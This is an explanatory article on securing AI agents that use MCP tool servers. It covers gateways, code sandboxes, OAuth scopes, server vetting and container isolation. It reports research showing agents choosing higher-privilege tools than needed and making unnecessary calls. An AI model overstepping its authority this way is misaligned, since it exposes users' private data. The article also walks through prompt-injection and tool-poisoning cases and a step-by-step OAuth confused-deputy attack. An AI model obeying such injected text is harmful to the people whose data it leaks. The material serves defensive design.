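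- **Kuadrant's gateway** had a route that skipped its normal login check and required only one shared value. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45070* (2026) explains that this value was either a default written in the source code or something that other users of the system could look up. A caller who had it could reach any registered server without passing the gateway's policy checks, according to GitLab.

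Attackers are also looking for systems like the ones in these three reports. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoy systems run by the security company Wiz recorded live attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers, including attempts to steal credentials and run commands.

A company can have someone else run the credential store, but then has to trust that operator. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes a hosted store of this kind. The user registers tokens once in a vault, and Anthropic's platform adds the right token to each MCP connection.

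### Code sandboxes

In late 2025, Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, and Anthropic each proposed that models should write programs that call the tools. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, describe Cloudflare's version:

1. The host fetches the tool lists and turns each tool into a function in the programming language TypeScript.
2. The model gets the function definitions and a single tool, which runs a program.
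3. The model writes a program, and the host runs it in a sandbox without internet access.
4. When the program calls a function, the request goes back to the host, which adds the access token and forwards the call to the right server.
5. Only what the program prints returns to the model's context.

The main motive is efficiency. Anthropic's *Code Execution with MCP* gives an example in which loading only the necessary tool definitions cuts usage from 150,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) to 2,000. AIMultiple, a consultancy, measured a smaller saving of 77.4%. Its agent read 78.5% fewer tokens but wrote 2.2 times as many because it had to produce code.

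The design also improves security. Varda and Pai say the model "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys" because the access tokens never enter the sandbox. This is true of the tokens that the host holds, but a program can still leak a password stored in a document that one of the tools can read.

The other benefit is that data can pass between servers without entering the model's context. In Anthropic's example, customer contacts are copied from a spreadsheet into a sales system. The host replaces names and addresses with placeholders before the model can read them, then restores the real values in the call to the sales system. An instruction hidden in a spreadsheet cell is also less likely to affect the model if the program never prints that cell.

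But a sandbox doesn't make a dangerous combination of tools safe. If the office assistant's programs can call both the mail and message functions, an injected instruction can lead the model to write a program that forwards the mailbox, possibly in one run and without any of the emails appearing in the conversation. If the host asks for approval only before running the program, the user has to judge code instead of a recipient and a message. A host can avoid this by also checking each function call as it leaves the sandbox.

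Tool poisoning remains possible too, because each tool's description becomes a comment in the function definitions that the model reads. One definition in Varda and Pai's example includes an instruction to always call a certain function first for questions about a particular project. That instruction is harmless, but a hostile server could put a harmful one in the same place.

Sandboxes can also concentrate authority. Carey's *Code Mode* presents a single MCP server for Cloudflare's entire API. A company that adopts such a server depends on the limits of the credential it supplies, since the list of tools no longer restricts much. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) combines a sandbox with a gateway. By default, the portal replaces the tools of all the servers behind it with one code tool.

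The company must also set up a secure place to run generated code, with resource limits and someone to monitor it, as Anthropic acknowledges. Nordic APIs' *How Code Mode Builds on MCP for Agent Tooling* adds that developers may have to debug the model's programs and that companies with strict compliance rules may need to audit the sandbox.

### Separate agents

Only one of the six layouts, giving each agent its own context and servers, directly divides what the model reads. A web page that one agent reads cannot influence another agent's calls unless something passes the text to that other agent.

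In a common design, an orchestrator agent receives the user's request, divides it among sub-agents and reads their answers. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn that sub-agents can bring hidden prompts, separate memories, their own credentials and "opportunities for authority to drift". They say that in a well-formed system, authority only shrinks as one agent delegates to the next.

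Suppose the office assistant has separate sub-agents for the web, the database and messages, and none of them has a dangerous pair of tools. The web agent reads a hostile page and includes the page's instructions in its answer. The orchestrator follows them, asking the database agent for the customer list and telling the message agent to send it out. The orchestrator has no tools of its own, but it has all three properties of the lethal trifecta through its sub-agents.

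For the expected-loss calculation, agents that freely exchange text therefore count as one shared context. They are contained only if the handover between them is narrow, for example because a person checks it or the host passes on only a number or a date.

Separate agents are also less convenient. Users have to know which agent can do what, and the system may have to supply the same background information twice. A task that crosses the boundary takes longer or needs a person.

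### Choosing a layout for the office assistant

A designer can work through the decision in this order:

1. Decide which tools may share a context.
2. Within each context, separate tools whose developers, credentials or exposure to hostile input differ.
3. Add a gateway only if it will enforce rules that the hosts cannot enforce consistently.
4. Add a code sandbox only if the tasks involve many tools or large amounts of data.
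5. Estimate the loss if one component fails, and change the layout if that loss is unacceptable.

The first step is to split the office assistant into two agents, one for each safe context, which keeps its dangerous pairs apart. The private agent has mail, files and the database, and the outward agent has web fetch and the message tool. An orchestrator that reads both agents' answers would join the two contexts again, as would a shared memory or folder. When the sales manager wants to send a customer list to a colleague, the private agent can prepare it and the manager can send it from an ordinary mail program.

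In the second step, the file tool keeps its local server. Separate servers for mail and the database are worth the extra upkeep, even if the same team wrote both, because mail brings in text and attachments from strangers, and a flaw in the code that handles them could expose the database password. Web fetch also handles hostile input and should not run in the same process as the message tool's credentials. The assistant then has five servers in two contexts.

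A single user or a small team doesn't need a gateway for this, because each host can connect the right servers itself. With several hundred employees and different hosts, a gateway is probably justified for the remote servers. It must give each agent a separate profile, because presenting all its servers to both agents as one list would put the dangerous pairs back together. The local file server needs its own controls, since its calls don't pass through the gateway.

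With only five tools and short answers, the company has little reason to use a code sandbox. If it later adds one to process large spreadsheets, each agent should have its own sandbox with only that agent's functions.

With the earlier figures, and assuming that a compromised server reaches everything in its own context, the expected loss is 0.18 for the private agent's three services and 0.08 for the outward agent's two. The total of 0.26 is just over half the 0.48 expected if all five services share one context. Adding a gateway with access to all five services and its own 2% risk of compromise would raise the total to 0.35, unless the gateway's rules prevented some of the attacks.

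Most of the remaining risk is in the private agent. As designed, its tools cannot send anything out, but a compromised mail server could receive customer records in a tool call's arguments and pass them on. If the database is worth far more than the other services, the company should give it a third agent of its own to protect it from a compromised mail or file server. The user would then have to consult two agents for questions that need both an email and a customer record.

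## Giving each server, tool and task the least privilege

A good layout limits how far an attack can spread, but a tool may still have far more authority than it needs. If the office assistant's mail token allows deletion, an injected instruction can empty the mailbox, even if mail has its own server and nothing in the same context can send data out.

A designer can restrict authority at five levels. The table applies them to the sales manager's question about contracts that end this month.

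| Level | Limit for the office assistant | What enforces it | If an attacker controls the tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Only the database tool | Host | No protection |
| Allowed calls | Read records, never change them | Host, and the database account | The account's limit still holds |
| Arguments | Two dates, with no free-form SQL | Host or tool server | No protection |
| Returned data | Customer names and contract dates | A database view | The view's limit still holds |
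| Delegated authority | A token for this server that expires in an hour | Authorization server | The attacker can use each token until it expires |

All five limits help when injected text steers the model, but fewer help when an attacker takes over the server, because the attacker can then use the server's credentials without going through the host. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, therefore assume that every tool server can use the full scope of its credentials.

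*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) points out that an agent that only summarises email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting it. The host can leave those tools out of the model's context, but it must also refuse any call to them, because the model could still try to call a hidden tool after reading its name in an injected instruction.

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that uses GitHub's MCP server with an older type of access token. The token lets the assistant call about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

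The host can restrict a tool's arguments, for example by checking each message's recipient against a list of permitted domains. The check has to compare the whole domain, because an address at `company.com.example.net` contains `company.com` but belongs to someone else.

A database view, which is a stored query that users can read like a table, can limit the data a tool returns. The company can define a view that contains only customer names and the end dates of current contracts, and give the assistant's account the right to read it (`GRANT SELECT ON current_contracts TO assistant`). The account needs no access to the customer table itself, so neither the model nor a compromised server can use it to read phone numbers or payment details. The view also leaves out comments that customers have typed into a web form. This removes one source of untrusted text, but the name field is still another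 if customers can put instructions in it.

**Delegated authority.** A user delegates authority when they let a program act for them. On remote servers, this usually happens through OAuth.

### OAuth tokens and scopes

If the manager gave the assistant a mail password, the assistant could do everything the manager can do, until someone changed the password. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, which can cover only some actions and expire quickly. The program that issues tokens is called the authorization server. For the office assistant's mail server, the process works like this:

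1. The client sends the manager's browser to the authorization server and requests certain scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail.
2. The manager logs in there and approves the request. The assistant never receives the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client's address with a temporary code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It must also present a secret that it created at the start, so someone who steals only the code cannot use it.
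5. The client attaches the token to each request, and the mail server checks it before doing any work.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires each server to reject tokens issued for any other. If the hobbyist's recipe server tried to use the token the host sent it to access the mail server, the mail server would reject it. Separate servers limit the damage from a stolen token, but only if every server performs this check.

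A server has to apply its own access rules even when a token has the right scope. A token may allow its holder to read mail, but the server still has to check whose mailbox the request names. The protocol's security guidance lists relying on the token's scopes alone as a common mistake. It also lists defining scopes that cover everything and requesting unrelated permissions to avoid asking again later.

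The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes. When the agent attempts something that needs another scope, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the client requests it. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) says clients should keep the scopes they have already requested when they ask for a new one. This prevents the agent from losing permissions partway through a long task, but it also means the agent's authority tends to grow as it works.

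Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), authorization is optional, and local servers that use stdio should take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings they receive when they start, instead of following MCP's authorization process. Such a credential is often a long-lived key with fixed permissions, so the operator has to limit those permissions when creating the key.

### Passing a user's token to another service

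The assistant's mail server needs access to the mail service behind it. MCP forbids the server from accepting a token that the mail service issued to the user and forwarding it with each request, a practice called token passthrough.

An MCP server that accepts tokens issued for a mail service and forwards them may be unable to tell which client is calling, and the mail service's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong program. Anyone who steals one of these tokens can use the MCP server as a relay to extract data. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token to access the others. Breaking into one of five separate servers that all forwarded a company-wide token would therefore expose the other four.

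The correct design uses two tokens. The host sends one that names the MCP server, and the MCP server obtains another from the mail service's authorization server. The second token can then grant fewer rights than the user has.

### An authorization proxy that becomes a confused deputy

Some MCP servers act as proxies, connecting many clients to an outside service under one identity. In Schneider's example, such a proxy showed Bob Alice's salary because it lost track of who had consented. Model Context Protocol describes an attack on the same kind of proxy by an outsider. Suppose the company's customer records are with an outside provider, and a proxy connects the office assistant to it:

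1. An employee approves the proxy's access on the provider's website, which stores a cookie in the browser to remember the decision.
2. The attacker registers a program of their own with the proxy and gives an address they control as the place to send codes.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts an authorization request for this program.
4. The employee clicks the link. The provider finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's identity and skips the consent page.
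5. The proxy receives the provider's approval, creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and reads customer records through the proxy as that employee.

The employee agreed to let the office assistant use the proxy, but the provider received only the proxy's identity, so it applied that consent to the attacker's program too.

The attack requires a proxy that uses one fixed identity, accepts new clients automatically and doesn't ask users for consent itself, and a provider that remembers earlier approvals. The proxy's developer can stop it by showing a consent page before contacting the provider. The page must show the requesting client, the permissions and the address that will receive the authorization code. The proxy must also record the decision for that user and client, and reject any address that doesn't exactly match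 the registered one.

### The authorization changes of July 2026

A host connected to servers from different suppliers may also deal with several authorization servers. A hostile one can try a mix-up attack, in which the client sends it a code or token that an honest authorization server issued. The attacker may then be able to use the code to gain access.

Since the July 2026 revision, authorization servers should include their own identity, called the issuer, when they return a code. The client must check that the issuer matches the authorization server it meant to use before exchanging the code. Model Context Protocol's proposal only recommends sending the issuer, so the check may not protect a client if an honest server leaves it out. A host that uses only one authorization server can't confuse it with another. A company can get the same benefit with several tool servers of its own if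 they all rely on one authorization server.

The revision also binds a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them, according to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement. A client may receive an ID and a secret when it registers with an authorization server. If it reused that secret with a hostile authorization server, the hostile server could obtain a secret that works at a legitimate one.

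Automatic registration, which the attacker used against the proxy, is now deprecated. In its replacement, a client identifies itself with the web address of a document that describes it. This ties the client to a domain, but programs on a user's own computer remain hard to tell apart because they all receive codes at a local address. The specification recommends an extra warning for these programs. Fetching the document creates a new risk, because an attacker could supply an address inside the authorization server's private network.

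Tabata notes that these measures were already familiar in OAuth. They were more urgent for MCP because one client often connects to many servers run by different organisations.

### Central authorization in a company

Under ordinary OAuth, each employee approves each server. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reports that an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which moves this decision to the company, has become stable. It relies on the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in.

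An administrator approves a connection once, and employees receive access according to the groups and roles they already have. When an employee uses a server, the host sends a signed statement of their identity to the server's authorization server. According to Anthropic's documentation, the authorization server checks the statement's issuer and signature and confirms that the statement is meant for it, names the right client and hasn't expired. It then returns an access token. In Atlassian's version, which the company described as a private beta, Atlassian still issues its own tokens with limited scopes.

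This lets a company decide in one place who can use which servers, and spares employees a series of consent pages that they might approve without reading. But if an administrator approves a scope that is too broad, everyone in the group receives it, and no employee sees a request they could question. The extension only controls access to servers, so the company still needs rules for individual calls.

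### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

Broad permissions would matter less if an agent reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete the task alone. They made the lower-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

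Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

These rates depend heavily on the errors. Only 5 of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged choices were immediate. It made another 13 after one lower-privilege tool had failed and 35 after two had failed. Some of those later choices might seem reasonable to a person who had just seen two connections fail. The result still matters for security because tools do fail in practice, and an attacker who can make a narrow tool fail may be able to push the agent towards a broader one.

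Training one model to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer minimal privileges helped less once tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues then trained models to stay with lower-privilege tools, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0% with little loss of general ability. This training is useful, but the host can rule out a tool entirely by removing it.

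Agents also make more calls than a request needs. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and email. For example, an agent asked for a bank balance needs one call but may also fetch the transaction history and card details. All seven models made unnecessary calls, averaging about 0.7 extra per request.

The models made close to the minimum number of calls when requests were precise, but about 2.7 times as many as necessary when the same requests were vague. The study counts a call as necessary only if the user's words literally require it, so some extra calls may have been welcome, but human reviewers judged most of them unwanted or neutral.

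When the office assistant makes an unnecessary read, it puts more private data in the context, where a later injected instruction can use it. Zhang and colleagues had the model justify each planned call and removed the calls it couldn't justify, which reduced excess access to private data by 43%. The model that plans the calls also writes the justifications, so a successful injection might influence both. Of the five prompt-based measures the researchers compared, only an exact list of permitted tools greatly reduced unnecessary calls without making the models miss necessary ones. This result favours setting permissions for each task, but someone has to know in advance which tools the task needs.

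### Tasks with no single smallest permission

Even a careful administrator may find no single smallest set of permissions for a task. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the public tables in which Microsoft and Google list the operations that each permission allows. Xu calls a set of permissions minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. A task can have several minimal sets, each allowing something the others don't.

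Reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, is one such task. Two permissions are minimal:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

The principle of least privilege doesn't settle which permission to choose. A company might prefer the first if it is worried about a data leak, because that permission reaches fewer services, or the second if it is worried about damage.

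Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had no unique minimal set of permissions, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these percentages don't measure how often a deployed agent would face such tasks. Minimal sets for the same task can differ greatly in how many operations they allow. For editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal set allows 6 operations and another allows 265.

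Permissions with the same vendor rating often differ in how much they allow. Microsoft assigns each permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. For one task, two minimal permissions both have level 4, although one gives access to 355 endpoints (addresses that accept a particular kind of request) and the other to 11. An administrator should therefore compare what the permissions allow.

Xu also asked six recent models to choose from lists that mixed minimal sets with larger ones. They chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Xu told the models to choose the option with the least additional authority, and no tool failed during the test, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. Together, the studies suggest that models can usually recognise excess authority when asked to, but don't reliably avoid it while working on a task. Choosing a minimal set also didn't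 always minimise risk. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one.

Requesting permissions step by step, as MCP recommends, rarely led to excess permissions in Xu's simulations. A program that chose the narrowest option at each step ended with the smallest set of permissions for the whole workflow in at least 98.8% of 23,448 artificial Google workflows. Choosing between the options at a single step is harder.

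### Approval fatigue

A host can let the user decide which permissions to grant, but people may stop reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, and argue that people tend to approve broad increases in authority so they can get on with their work.

The 93% figure doesn't prove that users were careless, because most requests may have been harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and users approve 930 of the 1,000. They may have refused all 10 harmful requests or approved all 10. To measure how well approval works, a researcher would have to include requests known to be harmful and count how many of them users refuse.

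The figure does show that most interruptions changed nothing, so users have little reason to keep checking. The host can prompt less often by automatically approving harmless reads and blocking forbidden calls. It can then reserve prompts for calls that need the user's judgment, such as a message to a new recipient, and show the recipient and full text in the prompt.

### Narrowing permissions for each task

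A fixed set of permissions has to cover everything the agent might do, so it usually exceeds what the current task needs. Several systems adjust permissions as the agent works.

Progent enforces programmable rules outside the model, so it doesn't rely on the model to follow them. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to expand them. Being stricter about expansion makes sense for security because an unnecessary permission may help an attacker, while the risk of narrowing too far is an interrupted task.

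MiniScope records which OAuth scopes include others, then calculates the lowest-weight set that covers the agent's plan, using a weight assigned to each choice. The user approves the result. Xu points out that when several minimal sets exist, the selection depends on the assigned weights, and recommends showing the user the alternatives. The selection also depends on the plan, so if the agent has read hostile text before making it, MiniScope could select exactly the permissions that the attacker needs.

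Iyer and Babu's system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), controls which tools the model can see at each step. It hides any tool that can cause harm unless the goal requires it and a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, the tool for sending email can stay hidden until the user confirms the recipient.

RACG also prefers safer ways to reach a goal. It scores each possible sequence of calls as

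score = number of calls + *λ* × total risk

and takes the sequence with the lowest score. A read has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action 4. The operator sets *λ* according to how much risk matters.

Suppose the office assistant could change the database and the manager wanted to remove a former customer from the contract list. Deleting the record would take one call with a risk of 4. Finding the record, checking its contract and marking it inactive would take three calls with a total risk of 1. With *λ* at 0, deletion has the lower score, 1 against 3. At the default value of 2, deletion scores 9 and the safer sequence scores 5. The safer sequence has the lower score whenever *λ* is above ⅔.

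In Iyer and Babu's own tests, RACG stopped every injected call aimed at a hidden high-risk tool, and agents still completed tasks that required authorisation. The results were similar with seven commercially hosted models. The protection failed when injected text could forge the authorisation, so it depends on how the system confirms that authorisation. In one of their examples, the system confirms a recipient once the agent has read an email, relying on verified information about the message and not its text. If that information is only the sender's address, an attacker can meet the condition by sending an email. Asking the user to confirm the recipient would be safer.

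Parkinson and colleagues propose going further by charging agents for extra permissions. An agent would start with a small set of permissions and borrow more for a limited time, paying from a budget. The price would rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent with one of the three properties would pay 1.5 times the basic price, while an agent with two would pay three times the basic price and be refused the third property.

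A property would still count towards the budget after the agent gave up the permission, until the host discarded the context. Nobody has yet tested whether an agent would use such a budget sensibly.

### Misuse of authority that the task needs

Least privilege can't remove authority that the task needs, and an attacker may be able to use that authority. Iyer and Babu say that RACG doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation, or harmful arguments in a permitted call.

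Suppose the manager asks the outward agent to get a new price from a supplier's page and send it to a customer. If an attacker has changed the page, the agent may send the customer a false price or a fraudulent payment address, even though the host offered the right tools, the recipient was correct and the token covered the call. The private agent has a similar weakness even with read-only access. An instruction in an email could make it leave one customer out of the list of expiring contracts, and the manager might miss the renewal.

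Permissions for single calls do little to limit what those calls can do together. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting combined authority as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

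## Vetting servers and isolating their processes

Narrow permissions limit what a server can do with its credentials, but they don't restrict the program itself. The office assistant's file server needs no credentials, yet it could copy the user's private keys if it runs with all the user's rights. A company can reduce this risk by checking each server before connecting it and running it where it can reach little else.

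*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares published defences with the parts of an MCP system where attacks could be stopped. Most of the defences protect individual tools, leaving gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain. A procedure for admitting servers helps close the supply-chain gap.

### A procedure for admitting a server

1. Establish who publishes the server. Start from the website of the service it connects to and follow the link there, because registries contain many similar names.
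2. Choose an exact version and record its digest, a short value computed from the files that changes if they change.
3. Scan the code and run the server in a test environment without real data.
4. Read its tool definitions and record a hash of them, which works like the digest.
5. Fix the command that starts it, or the web address if it is remote.
6. Add it to a list of approved servers and name someone responsible for updates.

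A server's popularity is a poor substitute for vetting it. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of security warnings. High-severity warnings were most common in the second-lowest tenth by stars, at 18.6%, and least common in the top tenth, at 7.5%. Among servers of the same age and code size, more popular ones were less likely to have such a warning, but popular servers also tend to have more code, which raises the risk.

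Someone has to review the results of an automated scan. Kraishan checked 42 warnings of each type by hand. Of the 42 about dependencies without a fixed version, 39 were correct, compared with only 7 of those about command injection. The most common problem was a setting that could leave the server open to unauthorised callers, such as disabled authentication. It appeared in 9.6% of servers, or 6.8% after correcting for false alarms. The scan found no poisoned tool descriptions, though it would have missed disguised ones.

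For the test run, *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a tool that can run a server in WebAssembly, a restricted environment where a program gets only the access its operator grants. The server receives selected settings and one data folder, and the tool blocks or controls network traffic by default. Servers that don't support WebAssembly need a separate sandbox.

A short test can miss behaviour that starts later. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a weather server that changes its tool description after the third call.

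### Keeping the approved version

Pinning the server's version prevents a new release from replacing it unnoticed, but its dependencies can still change. Pinning a container image by its digest keeps both unchanged, because the image includes the server and its libraries. Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so the person responsible has to watch for them and approve each one.

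Tool definitions need their own check. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) states the rule as

def*ᵢ*(*t*) = def*ₐₚₚᵣₒᵥₑ𝒹*(*t*)

Whenever the agent calls a tool, the tool's definition must be identical to the one the user approved. To check this, the host compares a hash of the current definition with the recorded hash of the approved one. If they differ, the host disables the tool, shows the user what changed and asks for approval again.

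The hash should cover the whole definition, including the argument schema. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker can add hidden parameters or harmful default values to a schema. The host should sort the fields before computing the hash, so that reordering them doesn't trigger a new request.

According to *ETDI* (2025), many clients typically remember an approval by the tool's name or for the current session, and don't check the tool's full definition again.

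The public registry can't fill this gap, because its records do not include tool definitions. Kraishan compared the records across versions for 8,900 servers that had more than one version. In 40.6% of them, the server's summary or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same. About nine in ten of the servers that changed had a rewritten summary, which may be only a change of wording.

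More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A company should therefore pin the host name too, and treat a server whose host name changes as a new server.

A matching hash shows only that the definition is unchanged. The operator of a remote server can replace the code behind a tool without changing its description. The package digest would reveal such a change in a local server, but with a remote one the company has to trust the operator and limit the data it sends.

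The command that starts a local server should name the exact image or file. The host should store this command where the agent cannot change it, or an injected instruction could make the agent replace an approved server with any other program. The Coalition for Secure AI warns of "shadow" servers that run without authorisation or monitoring. A company can configure the host on computers it manages to start only approved servers.

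### Signed admission

A host could automatically check part of a server's approval if the server came with a signed statement from someone the company trusts. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a format for such statements. Metere works for Enclawed, whose agent software already uses the design.

The server publishes a short document at a fixed web address. The document lists the server's identity, publisher and version, and the sensitivity of the data the server may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted". It can also list the host names where the document is valid. A signature covers all these fields.

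The host checks the document before the first tool call, using a list of trusted keys that its operator locks at startup. For each key, the list also gives the sensitivity levels that its owner may approve. The host admits the server only if:

- the document is well formed and describes an MCP server;
- it has a signature from a trusted key that has not expired;
- the key's owner may approve the stated level;
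- the signature matches the contents;
- the level is high enough for the data involved;
- the server's host name is on the signed list, if there is one.

The host keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and checks every call against it, so admitting a server does not admit all its tools. In Metere's main example, an agent can search Gmail and create drafts through Google's MCP server, but the host refuses a call to delete everything. Google does not publish a signed document of this kind, so Enclawed relies on its own signed configuration.

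Metere used a language model to generate 27,025 tool names and 14,378 forged documents intended to get past these checks. The host refused them all, as expected, because tool names had to match exactly and the model had no signing key. The result therefore mainly confirms that the software follows its design. Other tests exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which didn't check whether a document belonged to the address that presented it.

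That weakness can return if the signer leaves out the optional list of host names. Anyone could copy the document to another server and the signature would still match, so the host would need another way to confirm the server's identity.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a trusted key approved the fields in the document. It does not cover the server's code or tool definitions, so both can change after admission. It also does not prove that the code is free of flaws or that the publisher is honest. The developer who added malicious code to postmark-mcp could have signed that version too.

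The design has no way to revoke a stolen key before it expires. MCP hasn't adopted the design, and a signed document is of little use to hosts that don't recognise the format. For now, most companies will have to rely on their own lists of approved servers and recorded hashes.

### Four levels of isolation

Vetting can miss a hostile server, and an honest server can have a flaw that lets an attacker take it over. Isolation limits the damage in both cases. The table starts with the weakest method.

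| Method | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Access to the private files of the user and of other servers | An administrator has to create accounts and share folders |
| Container | Access to other processes and to any folder the operator has not shared | Images to build and update, and a short delay at startup |
| Container with a strict system-call filter | Operating-system functions the server does not need | Testing, because a filter that is too strict breaks the server |
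| Virtual machine | Direct use of the main operating system's kernel | More memory, hardware support and more complicated file sharing |

When a server runs under a **separate user account**, the operating system blocks it from opening other accounts' private files. The server can still use the network and read any file open to all accounts, unless the administrator adds further restrictions.

A **container** gives the server its own view of the files, processes and network, but the server shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer. A flaw in the kernel may let an attacker escape the container.

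**System-call filter.** A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file. A filter blocks the calls a server doesn't need, so an attacker can reach fewer kernel flaws. Docker, the most widely used container software, applies a basic filter by default.

Google's gVisor intercepts most system calls and handles many of them in a separate program instead of the real kernel, according to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026). This protects better against kernel flaws but slows system calls. Sandboxes started from the same image may also share files, and an attacker may learn something about another sandbox by timing access to those files.

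Filters also work without a container. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines a Linux feature that limits access to files and network ports with one that filters system calls. It needs no administrator rights and added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. In a database test, Sandlock handled about as many requests as the unrestricted program, while Docker handled about 76% as many.

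Wang's company develops Sandlock, and the measurements come from one computer. The startup difference matters most for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, and much less for a tool server that starts once and keeps running.

A **virtual machine** has its own kernel. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) explains that a program called a hypervisor separates virtual machines at the hardware level. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

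Kata Containers run each container in a small virtual machine. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates this as stronger isolation than gVisor but slower than Docker. Small virtual machines can still start quickly. Wang and Zheng list startup times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, another small virtual machine, and 300 for Docker running without administrator rights, though they did not measure Firecracker themselves. They recommend small virtual machines when customers who may be hostile share a computer.

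For the office assistant's file server, a container with Docker's basic filter is probably enough. Web fetch and mail process material from strangers, so the company has more reason to run those servers in gVisor or a virtual machine.

### A policy for the file server

The isolation method matters little if the operator gives the server access to everything. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends read-only files by default, a list of approved network destinations, limits on computing resources, and no inherited credentials or environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts).

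Suppose the file server only has to read the sales manager's contracts. The host could start it with this Docker command:

```
docker run -i --rm \
  --network none \
  --read-only \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/manager/Contracts,dst=/data,readonly \
  --user 1500:1500 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 256m --cpus 0.5 --pids-limit 64 \
  registry.company.example/file-server@sha256:APPROVED_DIGEST /data
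```

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--network none` | The server has no connection to the network |
| `--mount` with `readonly` | It can read the contracts folder but not change it |
| `--read-only` | It cannot alter the program files in its container |
| `--user`, `--cap-drop`, `--security-opt` | It runs under an ordinary account and cannot gain administrator rights |
| `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | It cannot use up the computer's memory, processor time or process slots |
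| `@sha256` | Docker runs only the approved image |

The host can still communicate with the server through standard input and output, which `-i` keeps open. Account 1500 needs permission to read the folder.

A mount makes a folder on the computer visible inside the container. Mounting the manager's whole home folder would expose the private keys that the container should protect. The operator should never mount Docker's control socket, because a program that can use it can start a container with access to the whole computer. If the assistant needs to save documents, it should have a separate writable folder that no other server uses. The flaws in Anthropic's Git server showed how an attacker can combine two servers through a shared folder.

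**Secrets.** The file server needs no password or token, so the command passes none, but many servers do need one. A host that passes all its environment variables to every server may give each one the keys meant for the others, so it should pass each server only the variables that server needs.

A read-only file is often a safer place for a secret than an environment variable, because programs that the server starts usually inherit its variables, and error reports sometimes include them. It is safer still to keep the secret outside the sandbox and have another program add it to each request, as Cloudflare's code sandbox does.

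**Network destinations.** The other servers need some network access. For the office assistant, the limits could be:

| Server | Folders | Secret | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Contracts, read-only | None | None |
| Mail | Temporary folder for attachments | Read-only mail token | The mail service |
| Database | None | Password for the restricted account | The database |
| Web fetch | None | None | Public addresses, but not the company's internal network |
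| Send message | None | Token for sending | The message service |

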